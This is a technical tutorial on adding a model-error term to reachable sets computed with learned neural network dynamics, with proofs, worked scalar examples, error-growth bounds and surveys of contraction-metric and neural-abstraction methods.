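# Adding a model-error term to reachable sets computed with neural network dynamics

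## Why a tube computed with a learned model needs an error term

Reachability analysis computes the states that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to check safety before a system runs, because if no reachable state lies in an unsafe region, no run from those starting states enters that region. The system is usually a closed loop made up of a plant (a car, a robot arm, a chemical reactor) and a controller. The plant has a state x that changes over time. In discrete time, the controller π reads the state xₖ at time step k and returns an input uₖ = π(xₖ), and the plant moves to the next state xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state.

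Simulation alone cannot show that a system is safe, because it follows one starting state at a time and the starting set usually contains infinitely many. Reachability tools therefore compute how whole sets of states evolve under the dynamics. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition among such tools for control loops in which a neural network is the controller. The competition's benchmarks define the plant with equations. For example, the cruise control benchmark has six differential equations for the position, speed and acceleration of two cars, including an air drag coefficient of 0.0001. A proof based on those equations applies to the real plant to the extent that the equations are right.

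Many plants have no usable equations. For these, a network trained on recorded transitions can replace f. This network is called the surrogate and written f̂, and the surrogate closed-loop map is ĝ(x) = f̂(x, π(x)). Verifiers can handle surrogates without difficulty. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, let f be a learned model from the outset, and their first worked example bounds the next state x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a small network, over all x in [−1, 1]. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, handle loops in which the plant model and the controller are both networks, and their method is fast enough to replan while a robot moves.

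Computing a tube with a learned model f̂ proves something only about f̂. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics", and they suggest adding a bound on the model error. Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, criticize earlier work on Koopman models (linear models in a transformed state space) for the same reason: the proofs covered only the approximate dynamics, so the true system could still be unsafe. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still has this gap. It replaces a camera with a generative network and reaches a conclusion for over 80% of the state space on a benchmark that could not previously be verified, but no formal guarantee relates the network to the camera.

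### An example with one state variable

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. The plant is x⁺ = x + 0.1x² + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the controller is u = −0.1x. The surrogate is x + u, which omits the quadratic term. A network with two ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, can represent x + u exactly. The true closed-loop map is 0.9x + 0.1x², and the surrogate's is 0.9x. The starting set is the interval [0.4, 0.6]. Both maps are increasing over the range of states in this example, so tracking the two endpoints gives the exact sets.

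| Step | True system | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.400, 0.600] | [0.400, 0.600] |
| 1 | [0.376, 0.576] | [0.360, 0.540] |
| 2 | [0.353, 0.552] | [0.324, 0.486] |
| 5 | [0.286, 0.477] | [0.236, 0.354] |
| 10 | [0.194, 0.355] | [0.139, 0.209] |

After ten steps, the surrogate's interval covers about a tenth of the true one, and every plant run that starts above roughly 0.423 is outside the surrogate's interval. If the unsafe region were everything above 0.3 at step ten, the surrogate would pass the safety check by a wide margin, but the plant would fail it.

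The surrogate is reasonably accurate by the usual measure, the one-step residual, which is the true next state minus the surrogate's prediction from the same state and input. Here the residual is 0.1x², which is at most 0.036 on the starting set. But in a rollout, only the first prediction starts from the true state. Each later prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate. Starting from 0.6, the surrogate reaches 0.209 after ten steps, while the plant reaches 0.355, an accumulated error of 0.146.

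### Sets that a computer can add

The reachable set at step k contains every state that the loop can occupy at that step, and the reachable tube is the sequence of these sets over the horizon. Exact sets are rarely available. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and perhaps more. If the over-approximation misses the unsafe region, the true set does too. If it touches the unsafe region, the plant may still be safe, but the set is too loose to tell.

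To enlarge a set by an error, we take its Minkowski sum with an error set. The Minkowski sum A ⊕ B consists of all sums a + b with a in A and b in B. For intervals, we add the lower ends and add the upper ends, so [0.36, 0.54] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.26, 0.64]. Inflation here means enlarging a computed set in this way. When the error set is a ball or a box with the same half-width ε everywhere, ε is the error radius.

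In several dimensions, the amount of computation the sum takes depends on how the computer stores the set. A zonotope is stored as a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and consists of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ whose coefficients αᵢ lie between −1 and 1. In the plane it is a polygon symmetric about its centre. Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* that the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes can be computed exactly by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. A linear map is just as simple to apply, since it acts on the centre and each generator separately. For polytopes stored as linear inequalities, however, Althoff and colleagues list a computational complexity for the sum that grows exponentially with the dimension.

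Each inflation by a box in n dimensions adds n generators to the zonotope, which makes later steps take more computation. A twelve-dimensional quadrotor model gains 120 generators in ten steps. Tools usually limit this growth with order reduction, which *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) also applies. From time to time, the tool replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators. A neural network also maps a zonotope to a shape that is no longer a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose that shape in a new one. Both operations only enlarge the set, so the bound becomes looser but the guarantee still holds.

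### The recursion and its proof

Let X₀ be the starting set and W a set meant to contain the residual. The corrected tube starts at R₀ = X₀ and continues with

Rₖ₊₁ = ĝ(Rₖ) ⊕ W,

or any larger set that the tool finds easier to store. In words: take the image of the current set under the surrogate closed-loop map, then add the error set.

Suppose the residual f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x)) lies in W for every step k before the horizon N and every state x in Rₖ. Then every true trajectory that starts in X₀ satisfies xₖ ∈ Rₖ for all k from 0 to N.

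The proof is by induction. At k = 0 the statement is the choice of R₀. Now assume xₖ ∈ Rₖ. The true next state is

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)) = ĝ(xₖ) + [f(xₖ, π(xₖ)) − f̂(xₖ, π(xₖ))].

The first term lies in ĝ(Rₖ) because xₖ lies in Rₖ. The bracket is the residual at a state in Rₖ, so it lies in W by assumption. Their sum, xₖ₊₁, therefore lies in the Minkowski sum of ĝ(Rₖ) and W, and so in Rₖ₊₁.

The argument does not require linearity or continuity, and it holds in any dimension. A bound on the one-step error is enough for a tube of many steps because the proof applies the surrogate to the true state at each step, wherever in Rₖ that state is, and never compares the true trajectory with a separate surrogate rollout. Inflating the set at every step accounts for the accumulated error, but it also makes the tube widen over the horizon. If noise also disturbs the plant, the same proof holds as long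 as W contains every value that the residual and noise can take together.

Adding an error term to reachable sets predates neural surrogates. The recursion that Althoff and colleagues give for continuous-time linear systems adds a small ball at each step to cover the error from discretizing time. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to networks. If a network N differs from the plant's dynamics f by at most ε in each coordinate throughout a bounded region, then every trajectory of the plant that stays in the region is also a trajectory of xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ) + d for some disturbance d of at most ε in each coordinate. The model error can then be treated as a bounded disturbance, which reachability tools have long been able to handle.

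In the scalar example, the residual 0.1x² is at most 0.1 on [−1, 1], so we can take W = [−0.1, 0.1], with error radius ε = 0.1. The first two corrected sets are [0.26, 0.64] and [0.134, 0.676]. They contain the true sets [0.376, 0.576] and [0.353, 0.552] but are much wider, partly because W is symmetric and the residual is never negative.

### Where the bound has to hold

The proof assumes a bound on the residual at every state in the tube, but any error bound is established only on some region D of states and inputs. Before computing Rₖ₊₁, the analyst must therefore check that (x, π(x)) lies in D for every x in Rₖ. If the check fails at step k, the sets up to and including Rₖ remain correct, because their proof used only earlier steps, but the proof no longer justifies continuing the recursion.

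The example shows how the tube can fail outside [−1, 1]. The true closed-loop map has fixed points at 0 and 1, and above 1 the state grows without limit, while the surrogate predicts decay from everywhere. If the state starts at 1.2 and ε stays at 0.1, the surrogate predicts 1.08 and the inflated set is [0.98, 1.18], but the plant goes to 1.224, so the tube no longer contains the true state after one step. Over further steps, the upper end of the tube falls towards 1 while the true state keeps growing, and nothing in the computed sets reveals the failure.

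From [0.4, 0.6] the check succeeds. One step takes an upper end b to 0.9b + 0.1, which is at most 1 whenever b is, and the lower end likewise stays at or above −1. The tube therefore stays inside the domain [−1, 1] for any number of steps. This does not hold for every domain, because a wider domain gives the tube more room but also increases ε, which widens the tube. On [−a, a] the residual bound is 0.1a², so a tube that starts anywhere inside [−a, a] is certain to remain there only if 0.9a + 0.1a² ≤ a, that is, if a is at most 1. In a real application, the analyst may have to alternate between enlarging the domain and recomputing the bound, because a longer horizon needs a larger domain.

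*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) builds the condition into a motion planner by shrinking D, which it calls the trusted domain, by ε on all sides. If the surrogate's next state falls within the shrunken domain, the true next state falls within D, and the bound holds for one more step. This is equivalent to checking that the inflated set fits in D. The planner in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) checks the whole tube of states that the executed run might visit, since checking only the nominal path, the single trajectory that the planner intends, would not be enough. It also checks the inputs, because feedback corrections can push u outside the range that the data covered even when x stays within its range.

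The induction uses the residual only at states the plant actually reaches, which form a smaller region than the tube. Naderi and colleagues state their conditions on that exact reachable region. Nobody knows that region beforehand, because finding it is the purpose of the analysis. It is therefore safe to check the residual over the computed sets instead, since they contain the exact region.

### Three kinds of claim

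Papers on corrected tubes tend to use the same words (guarantee, certified, safe) for claims of quite different strength. A claim's strength depends on how the author knows that W is large enough, and the differences show in which cases each claim covers.

A sound guarantee means that xₖ ∈ Rₖ for every x₀ in X₀ and every step k up to N. It needs a proof that the residual lies in W at every point of D, and a finite sample cannot prove this without further knowledge of f. In the example, the proof takes one line because the plant's formula is known. Mathiesen and colleagues get their proof from functions that provably bound f from above and below on small boxes, so their guarantee applies to the f that those functions bound. If that f is itself a simplified description of a machine, the proof does not cover the difference between f and the machine.

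Other results also cover every starting state, but they guarantee that trajectories stay in the tube provided that an assumed constant L is at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input, so it can be used to bound the error between sample points from the errors measured at them. The error bound in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) holds only if the constant is valid over the whole trusted domain. For example, the residual 0.1x² has Lipschitz constant 0.2 on [−1, 1], but data from [0, 0.6] alone would never show a slope above 0.12. If an analyst used 0.12 for the whole interval, the theorem would still be correct, but its guarantee would not apply because its assumption would be false.

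The source of the constant therefore matters as much as the theorem. Naderi and colleagues write that methods based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the error radius from held-out data, "do not constitute formal methods". Yet their own containment theorem takes a Lipschitz constant and a measure of sample spacing as given, and they estimate both from data. In practice, their result seems a good deal closer to the methods they criticise than their contrast suggests. Knuth and colleagues also estimate their constants, but they give a probability that the estimates are large enough. That probability applies to the estimation, and if the constants are large enough, the guarantee covers the execution for all time.

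A statistical guarantee bounds a probability over random draws. Nath and colleagues state theirs in a typical form: for a random reference trajectory and a random initial state, the probability that xₖ lies in its set at every step up to the horizon is at least 1 − δ. This probability is the coverage of the tube. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample trajectories from a chosen distribution of starting states, train a surrogate on them, propagate sets through the surrogate, and inflate the result by an error term computed from further sampled trajectories. Since the inflation comes after the propagation and covers the accumulated error directly, the procedure needs neither the induction nor the domain check. Instead, a new trajectory must come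 from the same distribution as the trajectories used to set the error term, or from one within a stated distance of it.

In the scalar example, a tube can have high coverage and still miss some initial states entirely. If x₀ is drawn uniformly from [0.4, 0.6], the bare surrogate tube has coverage of about 11.5% over ten steps. A tube made of the exact true sets from [0.4, 0.59] has coverage of 95%, and a statistical method could correctly report that number. Yet every run that starts above 0.59 lies outside this tube at every step. An operator who always starts the machine at 0.6 therefore gets zero coverage, which is consistent with the 95% because that figure is an average over uniformly drawn initial states.

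The term "reachset-conformant" can cover two of these strengths. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a model reachset-conformant when its reachable sets contain those of the target system at every step, for all admissible initial states and inputs. It then follows logically that the system is safe if the model is. When they identify a model from data, they require containment only on a finite set of recorded test cases, which gives a statistical guarantee. A safety result for such a model applies to the system with the same probability as that guarantee, and for the same population of runs.

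## How a one-step error grows over the horizon

A bound ε on the one-step residual does not by itself tell an analyst how wide the tube will be after ten or fifty steps. The width also depends on whether the closed loop shrinks or magnifies the errors it already carries. Let xₖ be the plant's state, x̂ₖ the state in a surrogate rollout from the same start, and dₖ = ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖ the size of the accumulated error. Suppose that the surrogate closed-loop map ĝ has Lipschitz constant L, so two states a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later. Then

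dₖ₊₁ ≤ L·dₖ + ε.

The first term is the old error carried forward and the second is the new error. Starting from d₀ = 0, the bounds are ε, then Lε + ε, then L²ε + Lε + ε, and in general

dₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply kε. If the two runs start a distance d₀ apart, the bound gains a term Lᵏd₀. The number that multiplies ε behaves very differently on the two sides of L = 1:

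| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 6.11 | 15.94 | 57.3 | 1,164 |

When L is below 1, the multiplier never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the bound is useful on any horizon. When L is above 1, the multiplier grows exponentially, and a more accurate surrogate extends the useful horizon by only a few steps. The formula can also be used to find how accurate the surrogate must be. To keep the accumulated error under 0.1 for ten steps, ε must be at most 0.0154 if L = 0.9, but at most 0.0063 if L = 1.1.

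In the running example, ĝ(x) = 0.9x, so L = 0.9, and ε = 0.1 on [−1, 1]. The radius after ten steps is 0.651. Adding it to the surrogate's interval [0.139, 0.209] gives the tube [−0.512, 0.861], which contains the true interval [0.194, 0.355] but is more than eight times as wide. The set recursion of the previous section gives the same interval because ĝ is linear and there is only one state. As the horizon grows, the radius approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and the tube approaches [−1, 1], the whole domain on which ε = 0.1 holds.

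### Two ways to split the error

The accumulated error at the next step is g(xₖ) − ĝ(x̂ₖ), which compares two different maps at two different states. Adding and subtracting ĝ(xₖ) separates the two changes:

[ĝ(xₖ) − ĝ(x̂ₖ)] + [g(xₖ) − ĝ(xₖ)].

This split gives the recursion above, with the surrogate's Lipschitz constant and the residual at the true state. Adding and subtracting g(x̂ₖ) works equally well:

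[g(xₖ) − g(x̂ₖ)] + [g(x̂ₖ) − ĝ(x̂ₖ)].

Now L is the plant's Lipschitz constant, and the residual is evaluated at the predicted state. Mixing the two versions of the bound, for instance by pairing the surrogate's Lipschitz constant with residuals at predicted states, does not give a proven bound on the error.

The surrogate's constant can in principle be computed from its known weights, but this can be hard for large networks. Knuth and colleagues report that a method with tight bounds could not handle the networks they used. The residual bound must cover the whole tube, which is what the domain check in the previous section tests.

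The second split evaluates the residual at the predicted states, which the analyst knows before the plant runs, so anyone with a simulator of the plant can compute it. But this split also uses the plant's Lipschitz constant, which is unknown without a reference model. By the triangle inequality, that constant is at most the sum of the surrogate's and the residual's Lipschitz constants. In the example, this gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is the plant's exact constant on [−1, 1]. The residual's Lipschitz constant needs its own bound because a small residual can still have a steep slope. For example, 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) likewise notes that, for learned models, a Lipschitz bound on the surrogate alone does not bound the derivative of the residual.

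Which split gives the smaller radius depends on the horizon. Starting from [0.4, 0.6], the surrogate's predictions stay between 0 and 0.6, where the residual is at most 0.036. With the plant's constant of 1.1, the second split gives a radius of 0.036 × 15.94 = 0.574 after ten steps, slightly smaller than the first split's 0.651. After twenty steps, the second split gives 2.06, which reaches far outside the domain where the constant 1.1 holds, while the first gives 0.878. The actual error after ten steps is at most 0.146, so both ten-step bounds are loose. Calibrating the accumulated error directly on recorded trajectories avoids the multiplier, but the guarantee is then statistical.

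### Continuous time and the logarithmic norm

Suppose the true and learned vector fields of a continuous-time plant differ by at most ε, which is now an error per unit of time. If the learned field has Lipschitz constant L, the distance d between their trajectories grows at a rate of at most L·d + ε. Grönwall's inequality converts this bound on the growth rate into a bound on the distance itself. If both trajectories start at the same state, it gives d(t) ≤ ε(e^{Lt} − 1)/L.

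This bound grows exponentially when L is positive, even for a stable system, because a Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the field varies but not whether it pushes states together or apart. The system ẋ = −0.1x, the continuous-time counterpart of the example's surrogate, pulls trajectories together, but it has L = 0.1, so the multiplier over ten time units is 17.2.

Unlike L, the logarithmic norm can be negative, so it preserves the sign. For a matrix A, it is written μ(A) and defined as the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above. With the Euclidean norm, it equals half the largest eigenvalue of A + Aᵀ. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) uses this form. Kapela and Zgliczynski (2007) prove in *A Lohner-type algorithm for control systems and ordinary differential inclusions* that μ(A) always lies between −‖A‖ and ‖A‖. L in the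 formula can be replaced by an upper bound μ on the logarithmic norm of the field's Jacobian (its matrix of partial derivatives), provided the bound holds along the segments between the two trajectories. The multiplier becomes (e^{μt} − 1)/μ, or t when μ = 0. For ẋ = −0.1x at t = 10, this is 6.32 instead of 17.2. The sign can also be lost in discrete time. Bounding the step x − 0.1x term by term gives 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, whereas bounding the whole map gives 0.9.

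Kapela and Zgliczynski also warn against treating the model error as an unknown constant and computing the reachable set over all its values. Their counterexample is the oscillator x′ = y, y′ = −x. A constant error of size ε in the second equation never moves the state by more than 2ε. An error of ε·sin t never exceeds ε in size, but it resonates with the oscillator and moves the state by about 4.8ε after ten time units, and the deviation keeps growing. A surrogate's residual depends on the state, so it also varies along a trajectory, and the tube has to allow a different error at every moment. The bound based on the logarithmic norm does allow this. The logarithmic norm is 0 for the oscillator, so the bound after ten time units is 10ε, about twice the deviation that the resonance produces. Grönwall's inequality with L = 1 gives about 22,000ε.

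The multiplier depends on the whole loop, so testing the surrogate alone cannot reveal it. Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, derive a bound of this kind for a generator model that a neural network replaces inside a grid simulator. The growth rate in their bound is the generator's own rate plus a term for the coupling through the grid. In one experiment, they used no neural network and instead imposed an error of almost exactly 0.02 on the current the generator exchanges with the grid. The largest deviation in the simulation was 0.00775 with a strong grid connection and 0.01801 with a weak one, about 2.3 times as much. They propose estimating the bound's constants from the reference model, so an acceptance test based on the bound is only as sound as those estimates.

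### Where sets beat the formula, and where they lose

The scalar formula describes the error by one radius and assumes the worst direction at every step. Consider a surrogate with two states,

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂,

and an error of at most ε in each coordinate. In the maximum norm, which takes the larger of the two coordinates, the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The formula gives a radius of 113ε after ten steps. Propagating the error set itself, for instance as a zonotope, gives 5.96ε for x₁ and 2.00ε for x₂, and these values are exact. The system does stretch some errors in a single step, but it shrinks them soon afterwards, and the set records which errors those are.

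Keeping one radius per coordinate is often a good compromise. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two coordinates, the system satisfies e₁⁺ ≤ 0.5e₁ + e₂ + ε and e₂⁺ ≤ 0.5e₂ + ε, and iterating these inequalities recovers the radii 5.96ε and 2.00ε. Kapela and Zgliczynski prove a continuous-time version that groups the coordinates into blocks and bounds error growth with a matrix that has logarithmic norms on the diagonal and ordinary norms elsewhere. *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox for interval reachability, accepts either such a growth matrix or a single scalar factor.

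Changing the units also helps. Measuring the error by the larger of |x₁| and 4|x₂| lowers the Lipschitz constant from 1.5 to 0.75, so the system contracts at every step. The one-step error rises to 4ε in the new units, but the radius after ten steps is 15.1ε, far below 113ε. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) lets the units change continuously over time. Its sets are norm balls with a shape matrix, and their radius grows according to a logarithmic norm in the current shape plus a disturbance term, which can include a bounded model error. Any choice of shape dynamics gives a valid set, so an optimiser can search for the one with the smallest final volume and still have a valid set if it stops early.

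Set propagation can also give a much looser bound than the formula. One cause is the wrapping effect, the growth from enclosing a set in a shape that does not fit it. Suppose the system rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step. Rotation preserves distances, so L = 1 in the Euclidean norm, and an error of length ε per step gives a radius of 10ε after ten steps. A tool that stores axis-aligned boxes has to put a new box around the rotated one at each step, which multiplies the half-width by √2. After ten steps, the error box has a half-width of about 75ε. Zonotopes avoid this for linear maps, but some wrapping still occurs with neural networks.

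The other main cause is lost dependence between state and control. In the running example, the surrogate computes x + u with u = −0.1x. A tool that bounds the controller first and then treats x and u as independent adds [0.4, 0.6] and [−0.06, −0.04] to get [0.34, 0.56], whereas the exact result is [0.36, 0.54]. The width grows by 10% in a step where it should shrink by 10%, so the effective constant is 1.1 rather than 0.9. With ε = 0.1, the tube then leaves [−1, 1] at the fifth step, even though the controller stabilises the system.

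Algebraically equal formulas can also give different interval bounds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) evaluates two equivalent expressions for a contraction condition over the same input intervals. One gives [−5.75, 1.5] and the other gives [−5, 0]. The condition requires a value of at most zero, so only the second expression proves that it holds.

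### Feedback and the one-step law

In the running example, L is below 1 only because of the controller. If the plant replayed a recorded list of inputs instead, the surrogate would be x plus a fixed number at each step, L would be 1, and the radius after ten steps would be 1.0 instead of 0.651. A stronger controller, u = −0.5x, would give L = 0.5 and keep the radius at or below 0.2 at every step. At L = 0, no error would carry over from earlier steps, and the radius would be ε after each step.

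Knuth and colleagues build a controller that achieves this when a robot follows a plan. Their surrogate is control-affine, meaning that it has the form a(x) + B(x)u. The planner uses the surrogate to find a sequence of planned states x*ₖ. During execution, the controller measures the true state xₖ and solves

a(xₖ) + B(xₖ)u = x*ₖ₊₁

for u. According to the surrogate, this input puts the system exactly back on the plan. The plant misses by the residual, which is at most ε, and the size of the previous miss does not matter. By induction the true state stays within ε of the plan at every step, provided that a suitable input exists and the states and inputs stay in the trusted domain.

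In the running example, the control law is u = x*ₖ₊₁ − xₖ. If the plan is the surrogate rollout from 0.6, the plant is never more than 0.036 from the plan and ends about 0.006 from it after ten steps, compared with 0.146 under the original controller.

The equation has a solution for every target only if B(x) has full row rank, so the system needs at least as many inputs as states. The input must also respect the actuator limits. The planner cannot know xₖ in advance, only that it will lie within ε of x*ₖ, so it bounds the largest correction that any such state could require. With L_a and L_B as Lipschitz constants of a and B, and B⁺ as the pseudo-inverse of B at the planned state, the correction to the planned input u is at most

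‖B⁺‖(L_B·ε‖u‖ + L_a·ε) / (1 − ‖B⁺‖L_B·ε).

If the denominator is not positive, or the corrected input might exceed its limits, the planner rejects the step. The method computes ε from an estimated Lipschitz constant of the residual, so the guarantee depends on three estimated constants. In the experiments, each estimate is meant to be large enough with probability 0.975, which gives a probability of about 0.93 that all three are.

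Knuth and colleagues tested the law in simulation on a two-dimensional system with sinusoidal dynamics (70 start and goal pairs), a quadrotor model with six states and six inputs (100 pairs), and a seven-joint robot arm (25 runs). For comparison, they replayed the planned inputs without feedback, and also ran the law on plans from a planner that ignored the trusted domain. The worst tracking errors were:

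| System | Bound ε | With feedback | Without feedback | With feedback, domain ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | 0.215 | 0.199 | 20.92 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.142 | 1.265 |

On the two-dimensional system, feedback cut the worst error by a factor of about 100. Without feedback, the state drifted out of the trusted domain and diverged. The bound was also fairly tight on this system and in a separate test in which the arm had to avoid a table. In that test, the worst error over 20 plans was 0.107, and the bound was 0.111. For the quadrotor, the bound was very loose, even with the slightly larger worst error of 0.011 given in the paper's text.

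The last column shows that feedback does not replace the domain check. The feedback law chooses its input by inverting the surrogate, so its correction is wrong wherever the surrogate is. On the quadrotor plans made without regard to the domain, feedback raised the worst error from 13 to 153.

### Contraction metrics for systems with fewer inputs

Most vehicles and many robots have fewer inputs than states, so no controller can cancel the whole error in one step. It may still be able to shrink the error gradually, if someone finds the right way to measure it. A contraction metric does this with a positive definite matrix M(x), which measures a small displacement v by √(vᵀM(x)v). The rescaled units in the two-state example are a simple relative of this idea, with weights that do not depend on x. Let A be the Jacobian of the closed-loop vector field and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along a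 trajectory. If the matrix

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in a region, every small displacement shrinks there at rate λ. If the eigenvalues of M lie between a and b, a model error of size ε produces a tube whose Euclidean radius settles at no more than √(b/a)·ε/λ. The factor √(b/a) is the price of measuring in distorted units.

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* applies this to learned dynamics and does not require as many inputs as states. It also accounts for the possibility that model error grows as the system strays from the plan and away from the training data, which a constant ε does not capture. If the residual has Lipschitz constant Lₑ, the contraction rate falls from λ to λ − Lₑ√(b/a), and further if the feedback inputs also stray from the data. The constants reported for a six-state quadrotor are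 λ = 0.09, Lₑ = 0.007 and √(b/a) ≈ 7.3, which give a rate of about 0.04. Including the feedback inputs lowers the rate to about −0.06, so by these constants the tube still widens exponentially, though slowly enough for a short plan.

In simulation, none of the executed runs left its tube. There were 50 runs with a four-state car, 65 with the quadrotor and 10 with a rope described by 22 states and moved by two inputs. Replacing the varying error bound with the average training error led to violations in 6 car runs, 14 quadrotor runs and 10 rope runs. Keeping the varying bound but letting the plans leave the trusted domain led to violations in 43 car runs, 65 quadrotor runs and 9 rope runs.

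Later work varies how the error enters the tube. Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, train a network to predict the unmodelled part of the dynamics, and their controller cancels as much of it as the inputs can affect. They use held-out runs to set an error radius that covers whatever remains, including the part that no input can affect. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) uses a Gaussian process instead of a network, but it also describes the whole tube by a planned trajectory and one scalar size, so online planning takes little computation.

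This kind of tube also needs proof that the metric contracts throughout the region, because a low training loss shows contraction only at the sampled points. Harapanahalli and colleagues train a controller and metric together and certify a ten-dimensional region for a quadrotor in under ten minutes, not counting compilation. This is fast partly because a matrix result reduces the number of corner checks from more than 10³⁰ to 1,024. However, they work with known equations for the dynamics.

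For a learned model, Preciado shows when such a certificate carries over to the plant. Suppose that the matrix above has no eigenvalue greater than −η when computed with the surrogate. Let δ₀ bound the size of the residual and δ₁ the norm of its Jacobian, and let m bound how fast M changes with the state. If

η > m·δ₀ + 2b·δ₁,

the same metric also contracts for the true system, at a rate of at least λ. In one test on a polynomial system, η was 0.0386, and the theorem allowed a residual of about 0.003 with a derivative of about 0.003. The derivative used up roughly 85% of the margin. The condition still held at every sampled point when Preciado made the residual four times larger than the theorem allowed, so the theorem is conservative, though samples cannot prove that the larger residual is safe everywhere.

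The running example shows why the derivative matters. The surrogate 0.9x contracts everywhere, but the plant's closed-loop map has slope 0.9 + 0.2x, which exceeds 1 for every x above 0.5. Two plant trajectories that start between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore move apart at first, while the surrogate predicts that they approach each other. Even where the derivative is small enough, the contraction condition concerns infinitesimally close trajectories. To bound the distance between two separate ones, Preciado requires a path of starting states between them such that every trajectory starting on the path, not just the two at its ends, remains in the verified region.

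## Proving an error bound when a reference model is known

An analyst who has equations for the plant can compare them with the surrogate over a whole region, and not only at sampled points. The claim to prove is

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D,

where D is the domain of validity and f is now a reference model: a set of equations, a numerical solver, or a larger network that the surrogate should imitate. If the plant has inputs, x stands for the state and input together. A proof of this claim supplies the error set that the tube recursion needs, and the tube then carries a sound guarantee with respect to f.

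The usual reason to analyse a surrogate network when the equations are known is that the network is easier to analyse or faster to run. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces, and mature tools exist for piecewise affine dynamics. The original equations may contain square roots or nested exponentials that those tools cannot handle.

### Neural abstractions

The idea of pairing a network with a proven error bound, and using the pair in place of the equations, comes from Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*. Their plant runs in continuous time and may have a disturbance of its own, of size at most δ. A network N is a neural abstraction of the plant if ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε − δ throughout D. Every plant trajectory in D is then also a trajectory of

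ẋ = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

This is the continuous-time form of the disturbance argument in the first section. The approximation error contributes at most ε − δ to d and the plant's own disturbance at most δ, so d never exceeds ε.

This argument does not require f to have a Lipschitz constant. One of the benchmarks is a water tank with ẋ = 1.5 − √x, and the slope of the right-hand side is infinite at x = 0. Many reachability tools need bounded derivatives and fail there.

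To build an abstraction, Abate and colleagues alternate between training and checking. They sample points from D and train the network by gradient descent to reduce its error at those points. They then check the claimed bound with dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. The formula here is that x lies in D and the error at x exceeds ε − δ. If dReal finds such an x, they add it and some nearby points to the training data and train again. If dReal establishes that no such x exists, the bound is proved, because the search covers all of D.

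The last step is reachability analysis. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units corresponds to a polyhedron in which the network is affine, so the network becomes a hybrid automaton, with affine dynamics in each region and rules for passing between regions. SpaceEx then computes the tube with ε as a disturbance. Abate and colleagues compared this method with Flow*, which works directly on the nonlinear equations. The neural abstractions verified all six systems tested. Flow* was faster on two, taking 1.3 seconds against 215 on a jet engine model and 62 against 219 on a steam governor. On a third, with nested exponentials, its error bounds blew up before the end of the horizon, and it could not handle the other three, which have no Lipschitz constant.

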